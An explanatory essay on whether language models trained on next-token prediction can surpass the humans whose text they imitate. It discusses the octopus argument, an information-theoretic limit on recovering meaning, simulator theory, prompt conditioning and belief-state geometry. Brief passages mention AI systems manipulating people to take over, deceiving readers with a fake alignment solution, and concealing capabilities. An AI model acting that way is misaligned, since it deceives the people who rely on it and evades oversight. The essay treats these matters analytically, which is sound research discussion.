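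Silver and Sutton's own example supports this. AlphaProof, a system for proving theorems, began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by interacting with software that checks proofs. The checker tested whether proofs were correct, which the prediction loss does not do, but it provided no observations of the physical world. The game-playing program AlphaZero similarly found new strategies for chess and Go by playing against itself under known rules.

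The imitation argument therefore shows that a base model that matches its source perfectly will not correct the source's systematic errors when sampled without modification. It also shows that no amount of prediction will yield an empirical fact that no text bears on. A predictor can still find proofs, or combine observations that were never all available to a single writer.

### The octopus on the cable

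The linguists Bender and Koller (2020) claimed in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that a system trained only on linguistic form, meaning the marks or sounds themselves, has no way to learn meaning. *Climbing towards NLU* defines meaning as the relation between a form and a communicative intent, which is what a speaker wants to get across, usually about something outside language. It defines a language model as any system trained only to predict strings of text, so the training data contain forms but not the communicative intents behind them. Text seems to contain its meaning because the reader already knows the language.

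Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging text messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable and studies the messages for as long as it likes, without seeing the things they describe. Then it cuts B off and answers A in B's place. It might manage small talk. But then A builds a catapult for coconuts, sends detailed instructions and asks what B thinks. In another scenario, an angry bear is chasing A, who has grabbed some sticks and asks for advice. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fall back on vague, likely-sounding replies, and that A would eventually notice.

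*To Dissect an Octopus*, a long essay on the ensuing debate, explains that Bender and Koller used this story as an illustration and did not intend their conclusion to depend on how the octopus handles a particular bear. They claimed that some sufficiently sensitive test would expose a system trained on form alone. They therefore expected such a system's behaviour to fall short, whereas John Searle's Chinese room argument holds that a machine that follows rules doesn't think even if nobody can tell its behaviour from a person's.

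Many AI researchers objected that the octopus only ever has to produce text. B's replies follow some pattern, however complicated, and it isn't obvious why a brilliant learner could never work it out. A claim that *some* test will eventually expose the system is very hard to refute. The essay recounts a similar difficulty with the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of language puzzles meant to require common sense. In 2015 someone asked Leora Morgenstern, who had helped propose it, what it would mean if a statistical system passed. She replied that the challenge would not be the test they had thought it was. Systems later scored over 90%, and researchers did find flaws in the puzzles, but if people treat every passed test as a bad test, no result can show that they are wrong.

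Bender and Koller gave simple arithmetic problems to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that mostly got them wrong or didn't answer, and argued that such problems were beyond "any pure LM". *To Dissect an Octopus* reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen then tried their prompts on GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, which answered the arithmetic correctly. It also gave reasonable-sounding advice about the bear, but only after careful prompting. GPT-3 had been trained only to predict the next token, so the claim about arithmetic was wrong.

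The essay adds that such tests are often unfair to the model, because predicting text is a different task from stating facts. Allyson Ettinger gave the sentence "A robin is not a ___" to BERT, a network trained to fill in missing words, and its top two suggestions were "robin" and "bird", which might show that BERT had no grasp of "not". But people leave the obvious unsaid and write down what is odd, so "pigs fly" may well be more common in print than "pigs walk". A model could have learned that pigs don't fly and still give "fly" the higher probability.

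The octopus also has less to learn from than a large language model, which affects the argument. It has the messages of only two people, who had no reason to explain coconuts to each other. The web has recipes, physics exercises, and survivors' accounts of bear attacks. Thousands of people have written down facts such as a coconut's weight and how far a bent branch will throw it.

But description alone doesn't connect a word to the object it names. If a coconut and a mango washed up beside the octopus, it might not know which one the messages had been about. A very full description could help it tell, but only if it could match some of the words to what it sees and feels. So the thought experiment is still evidence against a text-only system recognising objects, but much weaker evidence against its reasoning about them in text.

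### A limit on recovering what a speaker meant

*A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora* (Cheng and Cotterell, August 2026) replaced the story with a theorem. It models communication using the meaning $M$ that a speaker intends, the utterance $U$, which is the words themselves, and the context $C$, which is everything else that speaker and listener share, including the setting, who they are and their earlier conversation. In an example borrowed from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, a builder shouts "Slab!", and the workers understand that he wants them to bring him one, because they are all on a building site.

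The uncertainty about the meaning that remains once a listener has the words, averaged over many utterances, is the conditional entropy $H(M\mid U)$. Cheng and Cotterell split it in two:

$$H(M\mid U)=H(M\mid U,C)+I(M;C\mid U)$$

The term $H(M\mid U,C)$ is the ambiguity left for someone who has both the words and the context. It is assumed to be usually small, because people mostly understand each other. The term $I(M;C\mid U)$ is how much the context reduces the uncertainty left by the words.

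The theorem turns this uncertainty into a limit on accuracy. Suppose there are $|\mathcal{M}|$ possible meanings, and a decoder, which may be any procedure at all, guesses the meaning from the words and is wrong with probability $e$. Then

$$H(M\mid U)\le H_2(e)+e\log_2(|\mathcal{M}|-1)$$

where $H_2(e)=-e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e)$. This is Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, and the reasoning behind it is short. Imagine correcting the decoder's guesses. Telling it whether a guess was wrong takes $H_2(e)$ bits on average. If it was wrong, naming the right meaning among the others takes at most $\log_2(|\mathcal{M}|-1)$ bits more. Together these corrections remove all the uncertainty, so they must add up to at least as much as the words left open.

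The limit still applies if the decoder works from a network's internal activations instead of the words. The network computes its activations from the words, and computation can't add information about what the speaker had in mind. Using a larger network or training it longer doesn't change this.

Take a dinner guest who says "Could you pass me that?" with five things on the table, and suppose that the words leave one bit of uncertainty. With five meanings, $\log_2(5-1)=2$, so the smallest possible error satisfies

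$$1=H_2(e)+2e$$

which gives $e\approx 0.17$. No decoder can be right more than about 83% of the time. It reaches 83% only if one item is that likely and the other four share the rest equally. If the bit of uncertainty is an even choice between the salt and the bread, the best decoder is right half the time. The theorem gives a ceiling, and the real limit can be well below it.

### Invented languages, dropped pronouns and colours

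Cheng and Cotterell first tested the bound on six invented languages, each with ten meanings, ten contexts and fifteen symbols. Ten of the symbols each had a fixed meaning. The meanings of the other five changed with the context, so that symbol 11 had meaning 3 in context 2 but meaning 4 in context 3. The languages differed in how often speakers used the fixed symbols, from never to always. A small neural network learned to guess meanings from symbols without the context, and its accuracy rose with the share of fixed symbols but never exceeded the bound.

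These languages are simple enough that the ceiling can be compared with the true optimum. In the language where speakers use fixed symbols 40% of the time, the best strategy gets all of those right and one in ten of the rest, for an accuracy of 46%. Fano's inequality gives a ceiling of about 66%. A network could therefore stay under the ceiling for reasons that have little to do with the theorem.

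The next test used Mandarin, whose speakers often drop a pronoun when the situation makes it clear. After dinner, one person can ask another something like "have chewing gum?" and leave out "you". Cheng and Cotterell took 904,996 short lines from television subtitles, of which 20.3% had a dropped pronoun. They fed lines to six models with 2 to 14 billion weights, three trained on text alone and three also trained on images. They then trained small decoders on the models' activations to try to recover the right pronoun out of twelve.

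The predicted ceiling was 94%. A simple rule that copies the pronoun if it is there and otherwise guesses "I" scored 85%, and none of the models did much better. Since 79.7% of the lines state the pronoun, the rule's score implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the rest. Reaching the ceiling would require getting about 70% of those lines right.

Cheng and Cotterell suggest that the missing information was in the pictures and social setting of the programme, which the subtitles don't include. That is plausible, but the models fell far enough short that the theorem can't be the whole explanation. The ceiling also seems to rest on a coarse description of each line, since the paper counts only thirteen possible forms, the twelve pronouns and the gap. Other words in a line can give clues to who is meant, so the true ceiling for whole lines may be above 94%.

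In the colour experiment, a speaker and a listener saw the same three colour chips, and the speaker described one of them with a phrase such as "Darkish red". Cheng and Cotterell kept the 38,975 rounds in which the listener picked the right chip. The decoders had to estimate the chip's colour from the description alone, to within 0.2 when each of the three colour dimensions runs from 0 to 1. The computed ceiling was 70%, and every model stayed below it. The listeners had an easier job, because a vague phrase is enough to choose among three visible chips.

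The ceiling for colours comes from a second theorem, about meanings that vary continuously, and its proof has a gap. Cheng and Cotterell choose reference points at least twice the tolerance apart and reason that an estimate within the tolerance must also identify the reference point nearest to the true meaning. This fails for meanings between reference points. Suppose positions run from 0 to 1, the tolerance is 0.25, the reference points are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the words reveal only which half the position is in. A listener who always guesses the middle of that half is within the tolerance practically every time, yet the method gives a ceiling of about 77% if all positions are equally likely. The 70% ceiling for colours is therefore an unproven estimate. The theorem for a fixed list of meanings, which covers the dinner table and the pronouns, is sound.

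### What the theorem limits

Cheng and Cotterell's theorem is about interpreting an utterance without its context. A native Mandarin speaker given one subtitle and no other context faces the same limit as the network. Cheng and Cotterell present the result as a limit on learning, on the principle that a system cannot learn what it cannot represent. But the theorem does not stop a model from learning what "you" means, since most of the lines state the pronoun.

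The theorem also differs from the octopus argument in what the learner lacks. Bender and Koller's octopus has a long record of the conversation, but nobody tells it what anything means. Cheng and Cotterell's decoders train on the correct meanings and lack only the context. A proof about these decoders therefore can't confirm the octopus argument, although both suggest that the missing information lies outside the words.

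Some of the context is itself text. Cheng and Cotterell count earlier conversation as part of $C$, and a language model usually has many pages of preceding text to work with. If $C_{\text{text}}$ is the part of the context that the model can read, the uncertainty it faces is

$$H(M\mid U,C_{\text{text}})=H(M\mid U,C)+I(M;C\mid U,C_{\text{text}})$$

and this is never more than $H(M\mid U)$. Suppose the dinner guest said a minute earlier that the soup was bland, and that this removes 0.6 of the one bit. The same calculation with 0.4 bits gives a ceiling of about 95%. Cheng and Cotterell leave the limits for such richer contexts to later work, and note that larger models than theirs might also come closer to the ceiling.

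The theorem has no bearing on problems that the text fully specifies. The number 8633 in Yudkowsky's list leaves no uncertainty, in the theorem's sense, about its prime factors. The moves of a chess game determine the position, whatever the person who typed them was thinking. A network could therefore become superhuman at factoring, chess or proof and still be no better than anyone else at predicting which dish a stranger wants.

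Cheng and Cotterell point out that the most capable models no longer learn from text alone. Post-training adds human preferences, some models train on images, and Silver and Sutton describe systems that run their own code and observe the result. Such training can connect the word "coconut" to what a coconut looks like, a connection the octopus lacked, and it can correct errors that imitation would have preserved. But a model still can't recover what a particular speaker meant if nothing in its input indicates it. The models trained on images had the same trouble with the dropped pronouns because they too received only the subtitle. At the dinner table, photographs of other meals would help a model guess what people usually ask for, but it would need to see where this guest is pointing to learn what she wants.

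## The view that the predictor and the writers it imitates differ in ability

A model can have everything it needs to give a good answer and still give a bad one, because the writer it is imitating would probably have done the same. People who stress this point treat the network's ability and the ability shown in its text as separate quantities. They distinguish this case from one where the model lacks information, such as when it can't tell which dish the dinner guest wants.

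The pseudonymous researcher janus, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, built a general account of language models on this distinction in the essay *Simulators* (2022). Janus calls a network trained to predict text a simulator, and calls the people, characters and scenes in the text it generates simulacra.

### Simulators and simulacra

janus explains the difference by comparing the network to the laws of physics. A student's wrong answer on an exam is evidence about the student's ability, not about the laws of physics, even though those laws govern everything the student's brain does. Another student, governed by the same laws, gets the question right. Similarly, a wrong answer from GPT-3 is evidence about the character that the prompt set up, and another prompt might produce a character who answers correctly. A test therefore measures one character at a time, and no test is guaranteed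 to measure the most capable one.

The comparison is loose, as janus acknowledges. A student has her knowledge in her own brain, but a character set up by a two-line prompt has almost none of its own, and any chemistry it knows comes from the network's weights. So it still makes sense to ask how able the network is. One could define its ability as the best performance any prompt would bring out.

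The Conjecture essay's main claim about ability is the "prediction orthogonality thesis", the idea that a predictor can simulate characters with any aims and any degree of skill, "bounded above but not below by the model's power". A predictor that improves can still predict foolish people, or the weather. A network that continues a villain's scheme will as readily continue the story with the oversight that ruins it. Training never rewards the network for the consequences of its text, so janus sees no reason for it to favor any character.

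janus also rejects the idea that the best writer in the data sets the limit. The most that a learner could extract is "the conditional structure of the universe implicated by their sum", where "their" refers to all the recorded sequences of events together. Conditional structure means what tends to happen under which conditions. Someone with records of many thrown balls can work out the law of their motion, then predict a throw at an angle that nobody has tried. A network that has learned how people and situations behave could likewise continue a conversation between two people who never met.

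The essay qualifies its argument by noting that most passages of text leave out much of what determined the next word. Several sets of rules may also fit the training text equally well but disagree about new situations, and some patterns may be too hard for current kinds of networks to learn. Finally, the data may not imply the conditional fact that somebody wants, as with the medical notes that left out how severe each case was.

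### How strong inference produces weak text

In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), an unfinished draft about GPT-3, the blogger nostalgebraist had already considered what this means for testing. The blogger wrote that because a good predictor has to reproduce each writer's mistakes, much of the task is "figuring out which capabilities you're not supposed to reveal right now".

Suppose an unfamiliar chess position has one good move, which a strong player finds 90% of the time and a weak player 30% of the time. From the game so far, a network has inferred a 95% probability that the player is weak. The best prediction for the good move is

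$$0.95\times 0.30+0.05\times 0.90=0.33$$

To reach this number by reasoning, the network has to identify the good move, estimate how often each kind of player finds it, and judge which kind of player this is. Sampled at temperature 1, it plays the move a third of the time. If it gave the move a probability of 90%, as if the player were strong, its expected loss on whether the player finds the move would rise from 0.91 bits to 2.28.

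The player's later moves are further evidence. If every position has the same odds, a run of good moves changes the prediction as follows:

| Good moves in a row | Probability that the player is weak | Probability that the next move is good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 33% |
| 1 | 86% | 38% |
| 3 | 41% | 65% |
| 5 | 7% | 86% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 90% |

The prediction in the last column never rises above 90%, even if the network could find the good move every time. Weak players miss the good move seven times as often as strong ones, so a single miss after five good moves brings the prediction back down to 69%.

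When the network generates the game itself, its own unlucky samples have the same effect. nost describes this as a peculiar way of failing a mathematics test, in which the model plays a student of unspecified skill and, after one stray mistake, stays consistent by making the same mistake everywhere. Unlike in LeCun's argument about drift, the text can get worse while remaining entirely human-like, because the mistake has changed which human the network is imitating.

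The network's output therefore gives probabilities for what would come next in a text like the one it is continuing, and what the network could work out affects them only so far as it helps to predict that. A sceptic in the thread under Yudkowsky's essay concluded that even an implausibly skilled text predictor wouldn't write something that manipulated people and took over the world, because none of its sources would have written it. The reply was that this assumes training produces exactly the predictor its developers wanted.

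The way moves are sampled can make the predictor a little better than the players it imitates. In the chess position, the good move has a probability of 33%, so always choosing the most probable move gives the good move every time, provided that no single wrong move is more probable. But if a trap attracts 40% of players, the model will fall into it every time. A commenter under *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* thought that the Maia chess programs showed something like this improvement. Each Maia network learned from human games at one level of skill, and the commenter believed that at least the weaker networks play much better than the people in those games.

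This explanation can excuse too much, since one can blame almost any bad answer on an imaginary bad writer. nost gives an example where it fails. GPT-3 began by nearly copying the Wikipedia article on a Harry Potter film, then invented a plot in which Dumbledore dies and later turns up alive in the hospital wing. The text ended as a cheerful review that called the film "very humorous", followed by the word "Advertisements". nost argues that nobody would have written this even as a joke, so the network's poor output wasn't an accurate imitation of a bad writer.

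To tell a hidden ability from a missing one, nost proposed testing networks as one tests a mouse, by putting food at the end of the maze. This means training the network, or a small addition to it, on the task itself, so that right answers lower the loss. If the ability still doesn't appear, it probably isn't there. Prompting alone underestimates what a network can do, but comparing networks this way can overstate the larger one's advantage. A larger network is better at inferring the intended task from the prompt, so its higher score partly reflects that skill.

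The draft also predicted that larger models wouldn't be smart in any way that GPT-2 was not. That now looks wrong, and nost had stopped endorsing some of the draft's claims by the time of publication. The argument about testing doesn't depend on that prediction.

### Asking for a better writer

If the output depends on which writer the network infers, one way to improve it is to describe a better writer. In 2023 Patel suggested to Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, that next-token prediction might never exceed human performance. Sutskever disagreed. He said one could ask a smart enough network what a person with "great insight, wisdom, and capability" would do, and the network could probably extrapolate even if no such person existed.

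Patel asked where the insight would come from, and Sutskever answered that it would be from data about regular people. To predict people well, a network has to learn how their thoughts, feelings and ideas lead to what they do. It should then be able to combine characteristics that no real person combines. He thought this would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

Chess ratings, which measure a player's strength, can illustrate such an extrapolation. Suppose players rated 1200 find a certain move 30% of the time, players rated 1800 find it 50% of the time and players rated 2400 find it 70% of the time, and no player in the training text is rated higher. A network that continued the trend would give the move 90% for a player rated 3000. But the loss doesn't reward this prediction, because it depends only on contexts that occur in the source. A network that treated 3000 as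 a misprint for 2000 would do just as well in training. The trend also can't stay linear indefinitely, since it would reach 110% at a rating of 3600.

Prose descriptions are harder to extrapolate from than ratings. Much of the writing about people with extraordinary insight is fiction, and a novelist can write that a character solves a problem without having solved it. A model prompted to write as a genius might therefore produce an ordinary author's idea of how a genius talks.

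Opening the record of an even chess game with the result helps only modestly, but it also provides some evidence about who is playing. Suppose strong players win 80% of their games and weak players win 40%. The header "White wins" then lowers the probability that White is weak only from 95% to 90%, and this change alone raises the probability of a good move from 33% to 36%. Naming a strong player as White would raise it to 90%.

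The Conjecture essay's best counterexample to the claim that a predictor can't outperform its demonstrators is the Decision Transformer, a network that learns from records of actions and their results. The user specifies the result they want, and the network predicts the actions that go with it. Specifying a result works far better when only good actions could have led to it. janus says the network matched the best systems for learning from fixed records, even though it trained on random behaviour.

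A small maze shows how a predictor could be more capable than the writers it imitates. Walkers turn at random at four forks, and each record begins with a header giving the number of steps the walker took to get out. The shortest route requires the correct turn at all four forks, which one walker in sixteen manages. Every record with the lowest step count therefore contains only correct turns, so a network that has learned to predict the records walks the maze perfectly when given that header, although no walker had any skill. A chess header that records a win excludes much less, because people win plenty of games with mediocre moves.

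The maze also has to be small enough for somebody to find the shortest route by luck. With forty forks, only about one walker in a trillion would find it. The training text would probably contain no such walk, so the network would have to piece the route together from parts of other walks.

### The proof that has been verified

The same method could be tried on mathematics. Another commenter under *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* imagined a prompt that introduces a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about the distribution of prime numbers, and describes the proof as extensively verified. The commenter thought it conceivable that a future GPT would continue with a valid proof, even if nobody in the training data could have found one. This would depend on whether such a proof could plausibly appear on the internet one day.

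The obstacle is that people who wrongly believe they have proved the hypothesis also say that others have checked their work. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 texts with this opening are by cranks and one contains a real proof. A network able to write the proof should then give a real proof a probability of only 0.1%. Lowering the temperature would probably make one even less likely, because it favours whatever cranks most often write.

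A more detailed prompt can help. By Bayes' rule, the real proof becomes the more likely continuation only if the added details are more than 999 times as common with real proofs as with the cranks' attempts. If 90% of real proofs and 1% of the cranks' attempts come with a reference to a good journal, adding such a reference to the prompt raises the probability of a real proof from 0.1% to 8%. A second, independent detail with the same ratio would raise it to 89%. Details are rarely so independent, because a crank who invents a journal reference may well invent a referee's report too.

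Someone with proof-checking software could draw 1,000 continuations from the unchanged prompt, with a 63% chance that at least one would be a real proof. The software would pick out any real proof, so the network would only have to produce one occasionally.

### Conditioning on observations

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines how much careful prompting could get from a very capable predictor. It compares a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. The language model's "camera" is the whole process by which events in the world lead to web pages, which developers then collect as training text.

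A prompt can't stipulate a fact. If someone conditions a camera model on a picture of a diamond in a vault, the diamond may be there, or a thief may have taken it and put a screen in front of the lens. Similarly, a prompt establishes only that certain words appeared, and the network infers what most likely produced them.

Hubinger and colleagues tried this on a version of GPT-3.5 at temperature zero, with prompts about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Given the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that unfortunately there was no single solution. When the heading followed the label "ARC Technical Report", which attributes the text to a well-known alignment research group, the model wrote an introduction announcing a full solution. Both results came from the first attempt.

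The second text promised principles and strategies but gave no solution, so only its claims had clearly improved. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't tell whether it was the model's best attempt. The model had also undergone post-training. When they tried some of these prompts on a base model, it mostly repeated itself at temperature zero, though it too seemed not to treat the heading as the start of a real solution.

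A network can also infer a surprising explanation for a text. Given a text saying that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area, a model that knows little about him might infer that he went home to his family. A model that knows he grew up in the Bay Area might infer an earthquake instead. A more knowledgeable predictor can therefore interpret a prompt in a way further from what its author meant. Given a solution to alignment dated today, it might infer that a hostile AI wrote the text to deceive people.

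*Conditioning Predictive Models* also explains why a model can fail to show an ability it has. If a model predicts only texts that could exist in the present, and nobody in the present could plausibly perform a task at a superhuman level, then the model will respond to a prompt for superhuman performance by predicting a failed attempt, even if the network has the ability to succeed. In the Riemann example, this would be like having all 1,000 texts written by cranks.

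Asking the model for a text from 2050, when someone might have the ability, may not work, because its training data contains no texts from the future but many written as if they were. Hubinger and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 tended to write as if "today" were still the present, even when instructed to write from a later date. They also asked an older model whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it accepted with earlier dates, though it might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100. It also accepted a report of snow in New York in July, so its answers are weak evidence of what it predicts about the future.

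A title such as "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" could introduce a serious work or an April Fools' joke. To rule out the joke, Hubinger and colleagues suggest a prompt that shows the textbook online on several days other than 1 April, along with detailed technical reviews and reports in reliable newspapers. They also suggest endorsements with cryptographic signatures, which are hard to forge. The person writing the prompt can't forge them either, so real researchers would have to sign an endorsement of a book that doesn't exist.

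Developers could make prompts more reliable by changing the training. They might label every training text with its true date and web address, so that a prompt could specify a reputable site in a later year. They might also train on texts in order of date, so that the model always predicts text later than what it has already read. Neither method guarantees that the model will extend the pattern decades ahead, and a label is still only an observation that someone could have faked. Hubinger and colleagues expect this approach to bring out human-level and slightly superhuman abilities, far below the limit janus describes.

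The Conjecture essay raises a different problem with asking for a finished article. An article usually presents its conclusions in an order that suits the reader but is poor for discovering them. If a network with limited computation has to write the answer first, the rest of the text may only rationalise it. janus therefore recommends a prompt that makes the network predict someone who is still working out the answer. Hubinger and colleagues agree that working in steps lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve in a single forward pass, but they warn that the steps are only as trustworthy as the reasoner the model is predicting.

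### Whether a predictor is a simulator

Yudkowsky ended his essay with the sentence "GPTs are not Imitators, nor Simulators, but Predictors." The difference could matter when a text prints a hash before its message, as in his example. The writer started from the message, so repeating the writer's steps doesn't help a predictor that has only the hash.

Some readers replied that "GPT" can refer to the network alone or to the whole system that generates text with it, and they thought "simulator" was a good name for the whole system. Another commenter explained that janus didn't mean a detailed internal model of each writer. The network has learned how text tends to develop, much as physical laws describe how the world develops, and generating text applies those tendencies one step at a time.

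So Yudkowsky and janus can both be right. Calling the sampling process a simulation doesn't imply that the network finds the next word by reproducing the writer's thoughts. But if "simulation" covers any process that generates text step by step, we also learn little from the term about what happens inside the network. One commenter suggested that the more a prediction has to reveal about a person, the more the predictor must contain something like a model of that person. Experiments are needed to find out how much of such a model a given network contains.

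A biologist in the same thread defended thinking of GPT as an imitator because it is useful in practice. Someone who wants code for an obscure variation on a known algorithm can guess that GPT will fail, because the internet has few examples to imitate. Thinking of GPT as a "predictor" didn't help the biologist make that guess. But the guess is about what the model will write, and the network might still be able to work out the code under another prompt.

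### Where the views part

A network could be under pressure to make superhuman inferences, lack facts that nobody wrote down, and still write like an average person. To that extent Yudkowsky, Sutton and janus are describing different things and don't contradict each other. They, and the others who have taken up their arguments, part on questions such as these:

- How much more computation does it take to predict ordinary text than to write it? Prime factors show that the difference can be enormous, but lists of primes are rare. If most text is about as hard to write as to predict, the objective has little practical use for superhuman inference.
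- Do trained models already predict text better than people? If they do while still reasoning worse than people, then skill at prediction is a poor guide to ability in general.
- Does training find the difficult inferences that would lower the loss, or does it settle for cheaper patterns? Kulveit expected limited resources to decide this, and janus's account of what a simulator could learn depends on how far training gets.
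- Can sampled text be better than the best writer in the training data? Sutskever thought in 2023 that the right prompt could achieve this to some degree. Silver and Sutton doubt that imitation will do so across many important subjects.
- How much can a network do that ordinary prompts don't bring out, and does post-training uncover those abilities or create new ones? If it mostly uncovers them, prediction had already done most of the work. If it creates them, Sutton has a stronger case that systems need feedback from something other than text.

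## Does predicting a text take more computation than writing it?

Lists of primes are an extreme case of text that is harder to predict than to write. Much simpler sources show a smaller gap. Suppose a machine has two coins, one that lands heads 70% of the time and one that lands heads 30% of the time. It tosses one coin repeatedly and prints each result, with a 10% chance of switching to the other coin after each toss.

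To print this text, the machine has to remember one bit, namely which coin it is using. A predictor sees only the heads and tails, so it has to carry a probability instead. Before the first toss it gives each coin 0.50. If the first toss is a head, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the machine used the 70% coin to 0.70. Allowing for a switch, the probability that it will use that coin for the next toss is

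$$0.9\times 0.70+0.1\times 0.30=0.66$$

A second head raises this to about 0.76.

| Tosses so far | Probability that the 70% coin is next | Probability of heads next |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 50% |
| Head | 0.66 | 56% |
| Head, head | 0.76 | 60% |
| Head, head, head | 0.80 | 62% |
| Head, tail | 0.46 | 49% |
| Tail, head | 0.54 | 51% |

A long run of heads pushes the probability towards 0.84 but never past it, because the machine may have just switched. The order of the tosses matters too, as the last two rows show. After three tosses the probability can take eight different values, and after $n$ tosses up to $2^n$. An exact predictor needs more and more internal states as the text gets longer, even though the source has only two.

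Keeping track of the past improves the predictions very little. A predictor that ignores the past has an expected loss of 1 bit per toss. Remembering the last toss lowers the loss to 0.988 bits, remembering the last three lowers it to 0.980, and remembering the whole history lowers it only slightly further. Ruebeck, James and colleagues (2017), in *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes*, found a similar pattern in even simpler sources, where the odds for each symbol depend only on the one before. The difference between the minimum memory needed to predict a source and the minimum needed to generate it was largest when successive symbols were almost independent, which is also when knowing the past improves prediction least.

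### Belief states inside trained networks

The probabilities that a predictor assigns to the hidden states of the generating process, given the text so far, are its belief state. In the coin example, the belief state after one head is the pair (0.66, 0.34). The same idea works for any hidden Markov model, which is a source that moves at random among hidden states and emits a token with each move. If $\eta$ is the belief state written as a row of numbers and the next token is $x$, the new belief state is

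$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

The table $T^{(x)}$ gives, for each pair of hidden states, the probability that a source in the first emits $x$ and moves to the second. $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the new numbers, and dividing by it makes them sum to one.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for belief states inside small transformers. They illustrate the theory with a source that prints 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats this forever. A reader who joins at an unknown point can have quite different beliefs that all give the same prediction for the next token:

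| Read so far | What the reader can infer | Next token is 0 | Token after that is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All three positions are equally likely | 50% | 50% |
| 1, 0 | The next token is the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 0, 1 | The next token is the random bit | 50% | 100% |

A predictor that kept only its next-token probabilities would lose the distinction between these cases and predict less accurately one token later. But a transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so it may not need to keep its full belief state at every position. Shai and colleagues investigated this experimentally.

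Shai and colleagues trained one transformer on text from a source called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits the tokens A, B and C. Each belief state gives a probability for each of the three hidden states. These probabilities add up to one, so the belief state can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The belief states of Mess3 form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers recorded the 64 numbers that the network held at each position after its last layer, then used linear regression to find the two-dimensional projection of these numbers that best matched the belief states. The projected points formed the same fractal.

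A regression with 64 inputs might find a pattern that isn't there, so the researchers ran controls. The fractal emerged gradually over training, and it still appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief state belonged to which text, all the points collapsed into the middle of the triangle.

For Mess3, belief states that are far apart also give different next-token probabilities, so the fractal could reflect only what the network had to output. Shai and colleagues also tested a source that emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. This source has 36 belief states, many of which share the same next-token probabilities. Distances between points inside the network closely followed the distances between the true belief states ($R^2=0.95$, where 1 would be a perfect fit)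 and followed differences in next-token probabilities much less well ($R^2=0.31$). The network had therefore kept information about later tokens, although it was trained only to predict the next one. The close match to the belief states appeared only when the researchers combined the numbers from all the layers.

These sources had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, whereas a language model has tens of thousands of tokens and a source that nobody can write down. A full belief state for natural language would have more dimensions than the network has room for, so the network could hold only a compressed version. Shai and colleagues also didn't test how the network updates its beliefs. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposes that the transformer's attention mechanism, which brings in information from earlier positions,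 moves information around within the space of belief states. It adds that recurrent networks, an older design, contain the same geometry. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) extends the mathematics to a wider class of sources, for which a single list of numbers is still enough to work out the probability of any continuation of any length.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) moved from small networks to Qwen3.5-9B, an ordinary language model with about nine billion weights. Each prompt contained only a long string of tokens from a hidden Markov model. Linear regressions could recover the source's belief states from the model's activations, with a much better fit than for random or shuffled belief states. For every source except Mess3, the activations gave a better estimate of the belief state than the true next-token probabilities did.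 So the model could form beliefs about a source from the prompt, without further training.

This is good evidence that networks can track the hidden state of a source as well as imitate its output, but it isn't yet evidence of difficult inference. Updating a belief over $N$ hidden states takes about $N^2$ multiplications, which is only nine for Mess3. The computation becomes demanding only when there are very many hidden states. A source with 100 hidden switches, each on or off, has $2^{100}$ of them. If the switches are independent and affect separate tokens, a predictor can keep 100 separate probabilities. If they interact, it may have no such shortcut and have to approximate.

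### The murder mystery

In 2019, Sutskever argued that a model that predicts the criminal's name when a murder mystery reveals it near the end must have figured out from the evidence who did it. But the author may never have solved the case, and may instead have chosen the murderer first and then written a story to fit.

In general terms, a writer begins with a hidden choice $z$, such as the murderer, and produces a text $x$ from it. The predictor has only the text, and the probability of the text depends on every choice that could have led to it:

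$$P(x)=\sum_z P(z)\,P(x\mid z)$$

The writer needs a single $z$ and works forwards from it. To calculate the sum exactly, the predictor would have to consider every $z$ and how well each explains the text, unless it finds a quicker method. Considering every $z$ is easy with six suspects and impossible with $2^{100}$ combinations of switches.

The mystery novel is a weaker example than it seems. An author who wants the clues to point to one person has to check what a reader would infer from them, which is much of the detective's work. A reader can also guess from the habits of the genre, such as by suspecting whoever seemed least likely. And with six equally likely suspects, a predictor that ignores the clues loses only about 2.6 bits when the culprit is first named, in a book of perhaps 100,000 tokens.

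In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used the mystery to introduce a more exact argument, that a learner with limited computation may have to acquire skills and knowledge that the source of its data didn't use. They were replying to the view that a trained model can at best match the process that produced its data, and so a model pretrained on human data can't surpass human intelligence. They agree that no model can have a lower expected loss than the true source.

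### Structure for a learner with limited computation

Their measure starts from data compression. One can describe a dataset by giving a program that assigns probabilities to data, followed by the extra bits needed to pick out the actual data under those probabilities. A longer program is worth its length if it saves more bits than it adds. Finzi and colleagues consider only programs that run within a time limit $T$, and take the one that gives the shortest total description on average:

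$$P^{*}=\arg\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_T}\left\{|P|+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}$$

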